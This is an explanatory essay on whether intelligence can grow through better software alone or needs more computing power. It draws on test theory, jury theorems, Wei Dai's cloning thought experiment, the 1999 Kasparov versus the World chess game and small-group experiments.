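# Whether intelligence can grow without limit through better software, or only through more computing power

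## What the question asks

The intelligence of a person or a computer depends on both physical machinery and what that machinery does. People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how far intelligence can grow if the machinery stays the same. On one view, a mind on a fixed computer could keep rewriting its own program and become more intelligent each time, either without limit or up to a limit too distant to matter. On the other, better programs mainly help a machine reach sooner a level it would have reached anyway, and past some point only a larger or faster machine can go further. The disagreement matters in practice because chip factories and power stations take years to build, while a new program can be copied to every existing machine within hours.

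The same question can be asked about people. Could a thousand people of average ability, working together for as long as they liked, eventually do what one exceptional person has done, such as found a new branch of mathematics? Could one of them do it alone if she thought a thousand times faster? If either could, exceptional ability is a way of reaching the same result with less thinking. If neither could, something in how the exceptional person thinks achieves what no amount of ordinary thinking can. An exceptional brain is about as large as the others and its cells fire at about the same rate, so the difference seems to lie more in software than in hardware, although the two are hard to tell apart in a brain.

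### Hardware, software and operations

Hardware, or computing power, means the physical machinery of a mind. Two quantities, operations per second and memory capacity, describe it well enough for most purposes. Software means everything about a mind that could change while its hardware stays the same, including its methods, its learned knowledge and the way its parts work together. This definition is broader than ordinary usage, and it covers the billions of numbers that an AI system acquires in training as well as the code its programmers wrote.

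On a computer, software is clearly separate from the hardware that runs it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, begins its comparison of digital and biological minds with the fact that engineers have an AI system's complete code. The same code runs on any sufficiently powerful computer. The system's owners can pause it, move it to a better machine, or copy it together with everything it has learned. None of this is possible with a brain, where the same tissue holds the knowledge and does the processing. Learning a language, for example, changes the connections between nerve cells.

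Nobody is sure how much computing power a brain has, either. Nerve cells make proteins and switch genes on and off as well as firing, and it is unclear how much of that activity contributes to thinking. Readers raise this point in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and one of them gives the usual estimates of the brain's power as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations per second. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, describes a wider disagreement among experts at a 1992 workshop. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of a human brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

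Human history is a rough example of software improving while hardware stays the same. Genewein and colleagues distinguish genetic change, which is slow in humans, from the growth of shared knowledge and the division of labour, and they credit the latter two with most of the recent rise in what people can do. A physics student today has much the same brain as people had in 1500 but can solve problems that none of them could. But there are also far more people now, and paper, libraries and computers add memory and computation outside the brain. Strictly speaking, a notebook is hardware and the notation in it is software, and it is hard to say how much of modern physics is due to each.

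A universal computer is a machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described an imaginary one that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. The tape holds both the program and the data. Before then, a new task seemed to require a new machine, but a universal machine needs only a new program. Apart from their finite memories, practically all modern computers are universal, and so is a person with a pencil, a list of instructions, and enough paper and time. The hardware of a universal computer therefore determines how long a computation takes and whether it fits in memory, but not which computations are possible in principle.

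Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A machine that does a billion FLOP per second would take about 32 years to finish a job of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a machine a million times faster would take less than 17 minutes.

Software can make an equally large difference. Suppose the slow machine has to put a billion names in alphabetical order. A crude program goes through the whole list for each name to count how many come before it, which takes 10¹⁸ comparisons. A good sorting program needs about 3 × 10¹⁰. If a comparison takes as long as a FLOP, the crude program finishes in 32 years and the good one in half a minute. The good program is about thirty million times faster on the same hardware and produces the same list. People who say that better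 software only saves time have cases like this in mind.

Researchers measure gains from better software by algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program that set the standard in 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. They multiply that by a yearly gain of 1.5 times in computing per dollar and 2.5 times in spending, get 11.25, and round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", which is physical computing power times algorithmic efficiency. This calculation is convenient, but it treats a better program as equivalent to a bigger machine. Because algorithmic efficiency is measured at a fixed level of performance, it cannot show whether a new program does something that the old one could not have done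 on any machine anyone will build. Such a program would have greater capability, meaning a wider range of tasks it can do at all.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a mind might far surpass a human one, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom takes this to mean that it does intellectual work humans cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster or more numerous to do so.

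Speed is the easiest of these to picture. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a computer simulation of a human brain that runs faster than the original. At ten thousand times normal speed, it writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are roughly right, because five hours at the lower speed equal nearly six years of thought, and eight hours at the higher speed equal a little over nine centuries.

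Adding minds helps less than speeding one up. *Superintelligence 5* compares the two on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only somewhat sooner than one would. A group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication, so a single mind with a comparable speed-up should do at least as well at anything the group can do. The one exception given in the notes is that a group often contains people with different knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind might try various approaches in turn. The thousand average people and the one person at a thousand times the speed are therefore separate tests, because the crowd could fail through poor coordination where the fast thinker would succeed, and the fast thinker could spend her thousand years repeating the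 same unsuccessful approach.

Neither test settles whether enough speed can substitute for quality. Vinge doubted it, and his example is still the best known. He called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, though he admitted he could not say precisely how. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would reach a single human insight in "a thousand years of doggy living". Most people answer no, because the dog would only have more dog thoughts, sooner. Vinge added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" before the speed-up might produce something different. Rewiring that adds no cells and no speed is a change of software as defined above, so this exception bears on whether better software alone can increase intelligence.

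The example of the fast dog appeals to intuition. It makes it plausible that some minds cannot reach certain ideas, however fast they run, but it leaves open whether the average human mind is limited in the same way compared with some better mind. A person can work through a proof by following a list of instructions, which a dog cannot do. The physicist David Deutsch, who holds that every mind capable of explanation can reach the same ideas, would say that people have crossed a line that dogs have not.

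*Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's distinction between the direct and indirect reach of three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality). The forms are good at different tasks, but each could in time create the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things. For example, a fast mind of ordinary quality might spend centuries of its own time designing a better one. Genewein and colleagues write that running more instances of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent, yet they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence. These claims are compatible because the second is about the organisation the systems form together, not any individual system.

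### Four questions in one

People who argue about software and computing power often answer different questions. Four need separating:

1. Is there a ceiling, a highest intelligence that any program could reach on given hardware, by a stated measure?
2. How much headroom is there between present software and that ceiling?
3. Can better software do what no practical amount of speed or copying can?
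4. Does finding and using better software itself require more computing power?

Intelligence can have a ceiling only relative to some measure of it. Skill at noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, which children reach, because a player who knows the right replies never loses and no program can do better against a faultless opponent. A measure of general intelligence is harder to choose, but one candidate comes from Marcus Hutter's account of the best possible agent with unlimited computing power. Physics also limits the hardware. Genewein and colleagues list several limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information and the maximum amount of information that a finite region can hold. They add that such limits do not easily show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible, so knowing that a ceiling exists gives little idea of how much improvement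 is possible below it.

Whether better software can do what speed and copying cannot depends on what counts as "practical". A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person can in principle step through any program by hand, and asks whether quality is then anything more than speed. One answer is that speed shortens every task gradually, while a better method can suddenly make certain tasks feasible. For example, searching through every on-off setting of 200 switches takes about 10⁶⁰ trials. A machine that makes 10¹⁸ trials a second would eventually finish, but it would need more than 10³⁴ years, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time. A method that exploits some pattern in the problem might finish in a second.

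Other comments in the same exchange complicate this. According to one, quantity can sometimes make up for quality. For example, a clinical trial with an inferior statistical design can match a better one by enrolling more patients. Another comment describes a monkey that is given an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey knows it wants bananas but has no idea what program would get them. Speed helps only a mind that can work out what to run, and working that out is much of what people mean by intelligence.

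Better software may itself require more computing power. A better program might need more memory than the old machine has, or its inventors might have to test thousands of failures on large computers before they find it. In 1993, Vinge thought it far-fetched, though possible, that someone would build a human equivalent on hardware weaker than a brain by accepting that it would think slowly. He thought it more likely that the software would take many false starts and much experiment, so that thinking machines would arrive only once hardware was well beyond the brain's. Genewein and colleagues argue similarly that AI systems doing AI research, however fast they think, still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. A fixed stock of computers would therefore limit software progress too if most of the work is testing, but the difficulty is small if most of it is having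 the right idea.

The four answers can differ, as they do for cars. No car can go faster than light, but that limit is about three million times the speed of a very fast road car, which does about 100 metres per second. Tyres, air resistance and the price of fuel limit cars at far lower speeds. Similarly, a proof that fixed hardware limits how intelligent software can become could be correct but of little use for predicting where software will stop improving.

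## How many average people would equal one exceptional person

Suppose an exceptional mathematician has an even chance of solving a problem within a year. Now suppose average people work on the same problem for the same year, each alone. How many would it take for an even chance that at least one succeeds? If it takes 300, the mathematician is worth 300 average people on this problem. A model from educational testing gives rough figures and makes the assumptions behind them explicit, whereas most people answer by intuition.

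### A calculation from test theory

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the model in 1960, after earlier work on reading tests. It places people and problems on a single scale, so a person's ability and a problem's difficulty are numbers in the same unit. The chance that a person solves a problem depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

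Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies her odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e.

An expert whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time. A person 6 units less able has odds of 1 to 403, or about a 0.25% chance of success. If about 280 such people try independently, there is a one-half chance that at least one succeeds, so 280 average people match the expert. At a gap of 12 units, each person succeeds about 0.0006% of the time, and matching the expert takes about 113,000 people. Every 3 units added to the gap multiply the number of people needed by about 20.

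| Gap in ability (units) | Chance that one average person succeeds | Average people needed to match the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 14 |
| 6 | 1 in 404 | 280 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 5,600 |
| 12 | 1 in 163,000 | 113,000 |
| 18 | 1 in 66 million | 46 million |
| 24 | 1 in 26 billion | 18 billion |

If the gap were 24 units, matching one exceptional person would take more than twice the world's present population. These gaps are only examples. Nobody has measured how far a great mathematician is above an average adult in these units, and an ordinary test could not measure it because the mathematician would get every question right.

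Even when the gap in ability is fixed, the number of average people needed to match one expert rises with the difficulty of the problem. With a gap of 6 units, it takes 21 average people to match the expert on a problem she solves 99% of the time, and about 400 on one she solves 1% of the time. As problems get harder, the number approaches a limit of 403.

### Recognising a right answer

The figure of 280 assumes that someone can recognize the right answer. If nobody can, choosing one of the 280 answers at random gives a 0.25% chance of success, the same as asking a single average person.

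Some right answers are much easier to recognise than others. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given product may take years, but anyone with a calculator can check a proposed pair. Judging a new theory of gravity may take nearly as much ability as inventing it. Recognising the right answer can also be difficult when an AI model answers one question thousands of times and somebody has to choose among the results.

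Even a small error rate in checking can greatly reduce the crowd's chance of success. Suppose the checkers always accept the right answer but also accept one wrong answer in every hundred. About three wrong answers among the crowd's 280 will pass, and the crowd may not have produced a right one. If it picks at random from the answers that pass, it succeeds about 19% of the time, compared with the expert's 50%. Adding people barely helps, because they contribute both right answers and wrong answers that pass, and the chance of success never rises above 20%. Adding a second check whose mistakes are independent of the first would help more than adding any number of people, because it would raise that limit to 96%.

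When a group can't check which answer is right, it can vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a choice between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each person is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 people to do as well.

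If each person is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each of 101 people is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. This matters here because an exceptional person's most valuable ideas are often ones that most people would reject. Before Einstein, most physicists would have voted against the idea that gravity bends space and time.

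When a vote has many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If 10,000 people each have a 0.25% chance of finding the right answer, about 25 of them will give it. That is enough if the other 9,975 people spread their votes across thousands of different wrong answers. But on most hard problems some mistakes are common, and the right answer loses if even 30 people make the same one.

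Even people who vote in secret and never speak to each other may not be independent, because shared evidence, concepts and methods can lead them to the same errors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Suppose the evidence misleads people in one case out of five, and each person is right 40% of the time in those cases and 65% of the time in the others. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but a group of 101 is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a million more people does not improve the group's accuracy, because the same evidence misleads them too.

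A more careful version of the theorem could consider each kind of case separately, so that the shared evidence no longer makes the voters' errors depend on each other. But most people will be wrong in some of these cases, so the theorem's other premise fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but that the idea of infallible huge groups is untenable.

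The Rasch calculation also assumes that people's attempts are independent. If all 280 people learned the same standard approach in similar schools, and that approach fails on this problem, their combined effort is closer to one attempt than to 280.

### Problems with many steps

So far each attempt has been a single event, but important problems usually take many steps, each depending on the one before. If a problem has ten steps and an average person gets each step right one time in ten, she gets all ten right one time in ten billion.

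If people can check only the final result, they need about 23 billion complete attempts for a 90% chance of success. If they can check every step, they can assign 44 people to the first step, pass the correct result to another 44 for the second, and so on. This takes 440 single-step tries for the same 90% chance. If they try one at a time and move on as soon as a step is right, they need only about 100 single-step tries on average. Even one additional check, halfway through, reduces the 23 billion complete attempts to about 600,000 half-length ones.

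Herbert Simon, an economist who also studied how people solve problems, gives a similar example in *The Architecture of Complexity*. A safe has a lock with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they can set the dials one by one, which takes about 500 attempts. Simon compares these clicks to the signs of progress a mathematician looks for when trying to prove a theorem.

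Breaking work into parts also protects what a group has already done. Simon imagines two watchmakers who build watches from about 1,000 parts each and whose customers often interrupt them by phone. One has to start over whenever he puts down an unfinished watch. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. A research group that proves and publishes small results works like the second watchmaker, because it keeps most of its work when a member leaves or loses interest.

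The workers in these examples have the same ability throughout, and only their organisation changes. Since organisation counts as software, this is an enormous software improvement. The unorganised crowd takes about 230 billion individual steps to do what the organised crowd does in 440.

But the calculation assumes that someone has already divided the problem into steps and knows what the right result of each looks like. With the safe, the lock's maker has already divided the problem, and a fault in the lock makes it click when a step is right. In research, choosing good intermediate steps can be most of the discovery, and average people may be no better at that than at solving the problem directly.

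### Whether some number is always enough

The Rasch model assumes that everyone has some chance of solving every problem, since the probability of success approaches zero as the problem gets harder but never reaches it. This assumption guarantees that some number of average people can match one exceptional person. Anyone who believes that certain ideas are out of reach for average people will reject the model for this reason.

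The chance of producing a correct written answer is never zero, because a person pressing keys at random could type out a proof of any theorem. But for a 1,000-character proof and a 30-key keyboard, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁴⁷⁷, which is too small to matter. The practical disagreement is about how fast the chance shrinks as problems get harder. In the Rasch model, it keeps falling smoothly, by a factor of 2.7 per unit of difficulty. People who think exceptional minds differ in kind expect it to collapse at some point.

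Test results cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about chances of success too small for tests to detect. If 1,000 average people try a problem and all fail, each person's chance of success could be 0.3% or zero. A success rate of 0.25% across many problems is just as ambiguous. With that rate, 280 people would match the expert on each problem if every person had a 0.25% chance on every problem, but they would do no better than one person if average people always solved the same one problem in 400 and never solved the others.

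The best-known argument that many average people may not equal one exceptional person is about physicists. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an article on the introductory AI risk website AISafety.info, grants that companies can do far more than any one person when the work splits into human-sized pieces that many people can do at once, as in designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places. But the article argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because Einstein was thinking at a qualitatively higher level.

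This is plausible, but it is a judgement about an experiment nobody has run. In the Rasch calculation, 10,000 independent people match an expert who is about 9.6 units abler than they are. If 10,000 physicists failed to match Einstein, the most likely explanation would be that his lead was larger than 9.6 units, and a million physicists might still have succeeded.

The history of general relativity fits the calculation about steps fairly well. Einstein worked on the theory for about eight years. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him learn the necessary geometry, and in 1913 they published a version with the wrong equations. The final version of 1915 accounted for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Einstein therefore had a good check on the finished theory but few reliable checks along the way, and under those conditions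 a crowd needs billions of attempts. A shortage of checks would explain the failure of average physicists just as well as a difference in kind between their minds and Einstein's would.

Some writers on superintelligence make the stronger claim that no way of organising people with an IQ of 100 could imitate John von Neumann, a twentieth-century mathematician who did fundamental work on quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers. They argue that each new member adds less to a committee than the last. Others agree about committees but expect extra time to help more. They think a hundred very able people with a thousand years each might solve problems that no present institution can. But that example assumes people far above average, so it is little evidence of what average people could do with the same time.

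One argument for the crowd is that groups already do things no individual could. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers built the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that no single person could even have understood in every detail. When one member knows about magnets and another about software, the group knows more than any member could learn in a lifetime. The calculation leaves out much of what makes real groups effective, because it assumes that everyone attempts the whole problem with the same knowledge.

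Writing helps even more, because it lets a group keep its successes and forget its failures. Once somebody has a proof, thousands of people who could never have found it can follow and use it. In the Rasch model, each stored result makes later problems easier for everyone. If a good notation lowers the difficulty of a problem by 3 units, a crowd needs about a twentieth as many people to solve it. Over centuries, average people could reach results that were far too difficult for them at the start.

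However, much of what is in libraries came from exceptional people. An average engineer can solve many problems easily with calculus, but Newton and Leibniz invented it. Engineers' success with it shows that ordinary people can learn and apply an exceptional idea, not that they would have found it themselves. A fair test would need a society that had never had anyone like Newton, and there is no such society in history. The closest evidence comes from simultaneous discoveries. Newton and Leibniz found calculus independently, which suggests that the idea was within reach by then, but only for two of the ablest people in Europe.

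Simon's view of thinking also supports the idea that enough average people could equal one exceptional person. He holds that all human problem solving, "from the most blundering to the most insightful", consists of trial and error combined with rules of thumb that select promising paths. If so, an exceptional person searches the same possibilities as everyone else but wastes fewer steps, and enough extra steps would make up for worse selection. But good selection can save an astronomical number of steps, as the clicking safe shows. A group of safe-breakers who could not hear the clicks would eventually find the right combination, but they would need longer than the age of the universe. Simon's theory therefore supports the claim that some number of average people would be enough, but it does not make it likely that a society could ever assemble that many.

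A reader commenting on the AISafety.info article distinguishes minds that merely work in parallel from minds that someone has organised. The reader suggests that clever enough organisation could make many human-level minds emulate a greater one, since average people can follow instructions. But whoever designed the organisation would have to know how a greater mind works.

### Copies of an exceptional person

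If adding average minds works badly, one could add exceptional ones. *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), an online post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, proposes doing this in three stages. The first, MSI-1, is a group of 100,000 clones of people as able as von Neumann, educated from birth to work together on a common goal. MSI-2 consists of ten billion computer simulations of von Neumann's brain, running at ten times human speed, with institutions to keep them coordinated. MSI-3 has 10²⁰ copies running at a thousand times human speed.

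Dai wanted to show that humanity could build something powerful enough to control its own future even if AI can never improve itself rapidly. No copy in the three groups has a better mind than von Neumann had. All the extra power comes from numbers, speed and organisation, so the proposal depends on these being able to achieve a great deal once the individual minds are good enough.

He put the cost of the first stage at about $100 billion, at $10 million per clone. That would pay for 10,000 clones, and 100,000 would cost $1 trillion. Much of the discussion under the post is about groups of 10,000.

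One reader asked why the world's many educated people are not already a superintelligence, and suspected that Dai was ignoring the difficulty of coordinating them. Dai replied that clones with the same upbringing would cooperate more easily because they would share values and goals, and that nearly all educated people today are much less capable than von Neumann. He guessed that 10,000 copies of the most capable person alive would achieve far more than the 10,000 most capable people. As evidence, he noted that very few people have a list of achievements on Wikipedia nearly as long as von Neumann's. One would expect many such lists if the 10,000th most capable person were almost as productive as the first.

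This evidence is weak. People rank higher on such lists if they worked when several fields were new and had famous colleagues, and another reader doubted that the lists are a good measure of genius. A third asked whether an average research engineer of von Neumann's time could have done the same work with the same materials and information. Nobody in the discussion had a way to find out. Dai accepted that cloning might add little, in which case he would settle for "MSI-0.9", a project that simply gathers 10,000 of the most able people.

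Another objection is that most clones of von Neumann would be less able than he was. Suppose that his ability was one in a billion, or about 6 standard deviations above average, and that genes account for half of the variation between people. The best guess is that he owed half of his advantage to his genes and half to upbringing and luck. A typical clone would inherit only the genetic half and be 3 standard deviations above average, which is about one person in 750. On the same assumptions, a project with 100,000 clones could expect only about thirty to match the original. The figure might be higher with better schooling, or because he came from an able family. But another reader pointed out that chance affects how each brain's cells connect, even in identical twins. Simulated brains would avoid this problem because they copy the adult mind, including everything it has learned.

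Larger groups are harder to coordinate. A reader cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which Fred Brooks argues that adding people to a late software project makes it later because they must all learn the work and talk to one another. Among 10,000 people, about 50 million pairs might need to talk. Better institutions can reduce that number, and Dai relied on them increasingly in his later stages, but he left the most advanced ones "to be invented".

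Identical copies of one person can still gain the advantages of specialisation. A comment on *The economic costs of running a single John von Neumann* gives the example of a copy of von Neumann at 25 who wants to build a chemical factory. He makes a dozen more copies, and one spends a few months becoming an expert in chemical engineering while the others learn other subjects. The group then has as wide a range of knowledge as a human firm, with a more able person in every role.

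The copies would start with the same habits of thought, so if one failed at a problem for a deep reason, the others would probably fail too. Giving them different educations would make them less alike, but it would also weaken the shared outlook that Dai relied on to make them cooperate.

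## Kasparov against the World, and experiments on groups

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against a team that anybody could join. Chess has clear results and a long record of players' relative strength, so this game is about as close as anyone has come to testing a huge crowd against one exceptional person.

Kasparov played White and moved every two days. The World Team played Black and chose its moves by vote. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters on a typical move at about 5,000. Four strong teenage players served as coaches. After each of Kasparov's moves, they separately recommended replies, and voters had at most a day to choose one of these or any other move. The World played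 the move with the most votes, even without a majority.

People had reason to expect Kasparov to win easily, because Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had done so in 1996 against an internet crowd that also chose its moves by vote.

Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was the most important coach. On move 10 she proposed a queen move never played in a recorded game. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how she found it on an old pocket chess set and studied it for over a week. Her two grandmaster trainers looked at it, and two Russian grandmasters endorsed it. The move narrowly won the vote and led to a position that no book covered. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

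Unlike the other coaches, Krush then spent hours on the team's public bulletin board, collecting ideas and testing them. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, describes the tree of analysis she built there, which listed possible moves, the replies to them and the best arguments for and against each line. Anyone could read it, so people did not waste time on lines that somebody had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World played every move she recommended, sometimes against the advice of all three other coaches.

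Many people contributed ideas. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a world championship in Las Vegas during the game, suggested the World's 18th move, and a poster who called himself Yasha suggested the 26th. Krush liked Yasha's move but worried about certain replies, so the grandmaster Ron Henley spent a night working through them. The move then won the vote by 42.6% to 42.1%.

By move 50 each side had turned a pawn into a new queen, and few other pieces remained. Analysts later used a specially built computer table to prove that the position was a draw with perfect play. On move 51 Krush's recommendation lost the vote for the first time in forty moves. Some people claimed to have rigged the vote by voting many times, and one team member showed that he alone could supply 5% of the votes for a move. On move 54 the voters chose the move that lost the game, this time on the recommendation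 of Krush and the bulletin board. Étienne Bacrot, another coach, had suggested a queen move that would have held the draw. Four moves later an email problem delayed Krush's advice, and the voters chose a move that the bulletin board knew would lose quickly. On 22 October, after 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

The Independent's *Games* (1999), a chess column written during the game, quotes Kasparov calling it "one of the hardest matches I've ever played". He also called it "the most complex in chess history" and said he had put more energy into it than into any other game, including his world championship games. The event was partly his idea, so he had a motive to praise it. But his claims have some support, because according to Marko and Haworth, his analysis immediately after the game still did not find the winning method in the endgame.

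### Whether the crowd was average

Nielsen argues that the World Team played far better than any of its members could have, and perhaps better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his best. He thinks Krush's organisation made this possible. Several chess players who commented on his essay disagreed. They saw the World Team as Krush and Khalifman with a large following.

Chess ratings use the same formula as Rasch's model, in different units. A lead of 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, and a draw counts as half a win. One of the commenters put Khalifman about 150 points below Kasparov, which implies a score of about 30% against him, and Krush 300 to 400 points below, which implies about 12%. The median American tournament player was some 1,800 points below Kasparov, and would score the equivalent of about one win in 30,000 games if the formula holds over such a distance. In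 Rasch's units, the strongest people behind the World's moves were one or two below Kasparov. The median tournament player was about ten below him, and many of the voters were probably weaker than that.

Most voters had little to do with finding moves. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' suggestions, and that 10 to 20 people did most of the respected analysis on the bulletin board. A club player who voted in the game recalled that by move 18 he rarely looked at anyone's advice except Krush's, because he knew the others would follow her.

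The weakest voters did little harm, because their votes scattered. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If half of 5,000 voters choose at random, each move gets about 83 of their votes. If the other half divide evenly between two sensible moves, each of those gets 1,250 more. Once, 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves, and it made no difference.

This explains how the crowd avoided blunders but not how it played so well. Krush's recommendations drew on what dozens of other people had found, including players stronger than she was, so the voters who followed her were getting better advice than she could have given alone. Another voter had been certain that Kasparov would win easily, because he thought most people would pick one of the coaches' moves more or less at random, and a random choice among the moves of weaker players cannot be stronger than the players themselves. His reasoning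 would have been right if the coaches had worked alone.

The slow pace also helped the World. The commenter who compared the ratings said that in an ordinary game he could beat someone 1,000 points below him without looking at the board. He found the same people much harder to beat by email at a move a day, because they could look up openings and try out moves on a real board. Extra time and written knowledge can therefore make up for a lot of missing skill, at least in chess. He guessed that three ordinary grandmasters analysing together at this pace would be favourites against Kasparov.

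Both sides used chess software. Kasparov also had help from other strong players, and he read the World's discussions on the public bulletin board. Krush and Regan credit computers with one of the World team's most important discoveries.

The game therefore tested a way of finding good moves and getting thousands of people to follow them. This kind of organisation is software in the sense used here, and it worked very well for 50 moves. But the gap it had to close was one or two units, and the average players mainly contributed votes. A test of what they could do by themselves would have to exclude the grandmasters.

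Later games have the same problem. In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS reports that in 2025 a crowd on the website Chess.com drew with Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, who praised its "very, very sound chess". The game began from a randomly arranged starting position, which made opening books useless. But the crowd again had expert advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*. In *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Paul notes that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a team of his fellow Norwegians in 2014. A draw is much easier to get than a win, especially for a side that avoids risks. And by 2025 a free program on a phone could beat Carlsen, so it is hard to know how much of any crowd's play was its own.

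### Small groups and their best member

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals in more controlled conditions, though with far fewer people. In many early experiments, groups did better than the average person. AI Impacts' survey *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 study by Marjorie Shaw in which groups of four solved logical and spatial puzzles much more often than people working alone. But four people have four chances to find the answer, so a group would succeed more often even if its members never helped one another.

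A stricter test compares a group with the best of the same number of people working separately. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin et al., 2006) describes such a test with groups of two to five people. The letters A to J each stood for a different digit from 0 to 9, and participants had to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

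A well-chosen sum saves many trials. Adding A and B reveals fairly little, but all ten letters must add up to 45, so the two letters in the answer stand for 4 and 5. Anyone who thinks of this decodes two letters in one trial, and everyone else in the group can see at once that it works.

Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs did not beat the better of two individuals, as Scientific American noted when it reported the study. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) also found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on similar puzzles.

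These results show that people working together can solve a problem better than any of them would have alone. They don't show much about exceptional people, because the best of three people is not very exceptional. If ability follows the usual bell curve, the best of three random people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 113. The best of five is about 1.16 above, or an IQ of about 117. The rough figure for John von Neumann in the last section was 6 standard deviations above the mean. Since adding a fourth or fifth person brought no gain, there is no reason here to expect that adding hundreds more would close such a gap.

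Groups did less well in an experiment where the right answer was harder to recognise. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups of four with four people working separately to find a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had already ruled out, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule. Any member who notices a single counterexample can convince the others that a rule is wrong, but a member who has found the right rule may fail to persuade them, because no number of examples proves it.

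Shaw saw the same strength in her groups. On two puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that members rejected were wrong, and someone other than the person who made the suggestion usually spotted the fault. A group of average people may therefore be good at checking ideas even when it is poor at inventing them. This matters for the calculations in the last section, where adding a second independent check helped the crowd more than adding any number of people.

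### Whether some groups are more intelligent than others

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this by a general factor of intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for an equivalent in groups. They gave 192 groups, 699 people in all, a mixture of visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences in the groups' scores. The factor also helped predict how well a group would play draughts against a computer.

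Surprisingly, the factor was only weakly related to the intelligence of the members. Its correlation with their average score was about 0.15, so the average accounted for roughly 2% of the variation. The correlation with the highest-scoring member's score was only slightly higher. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation. This suggests that a team of average people who cooperate well could beat a team of cleverer people who don't.

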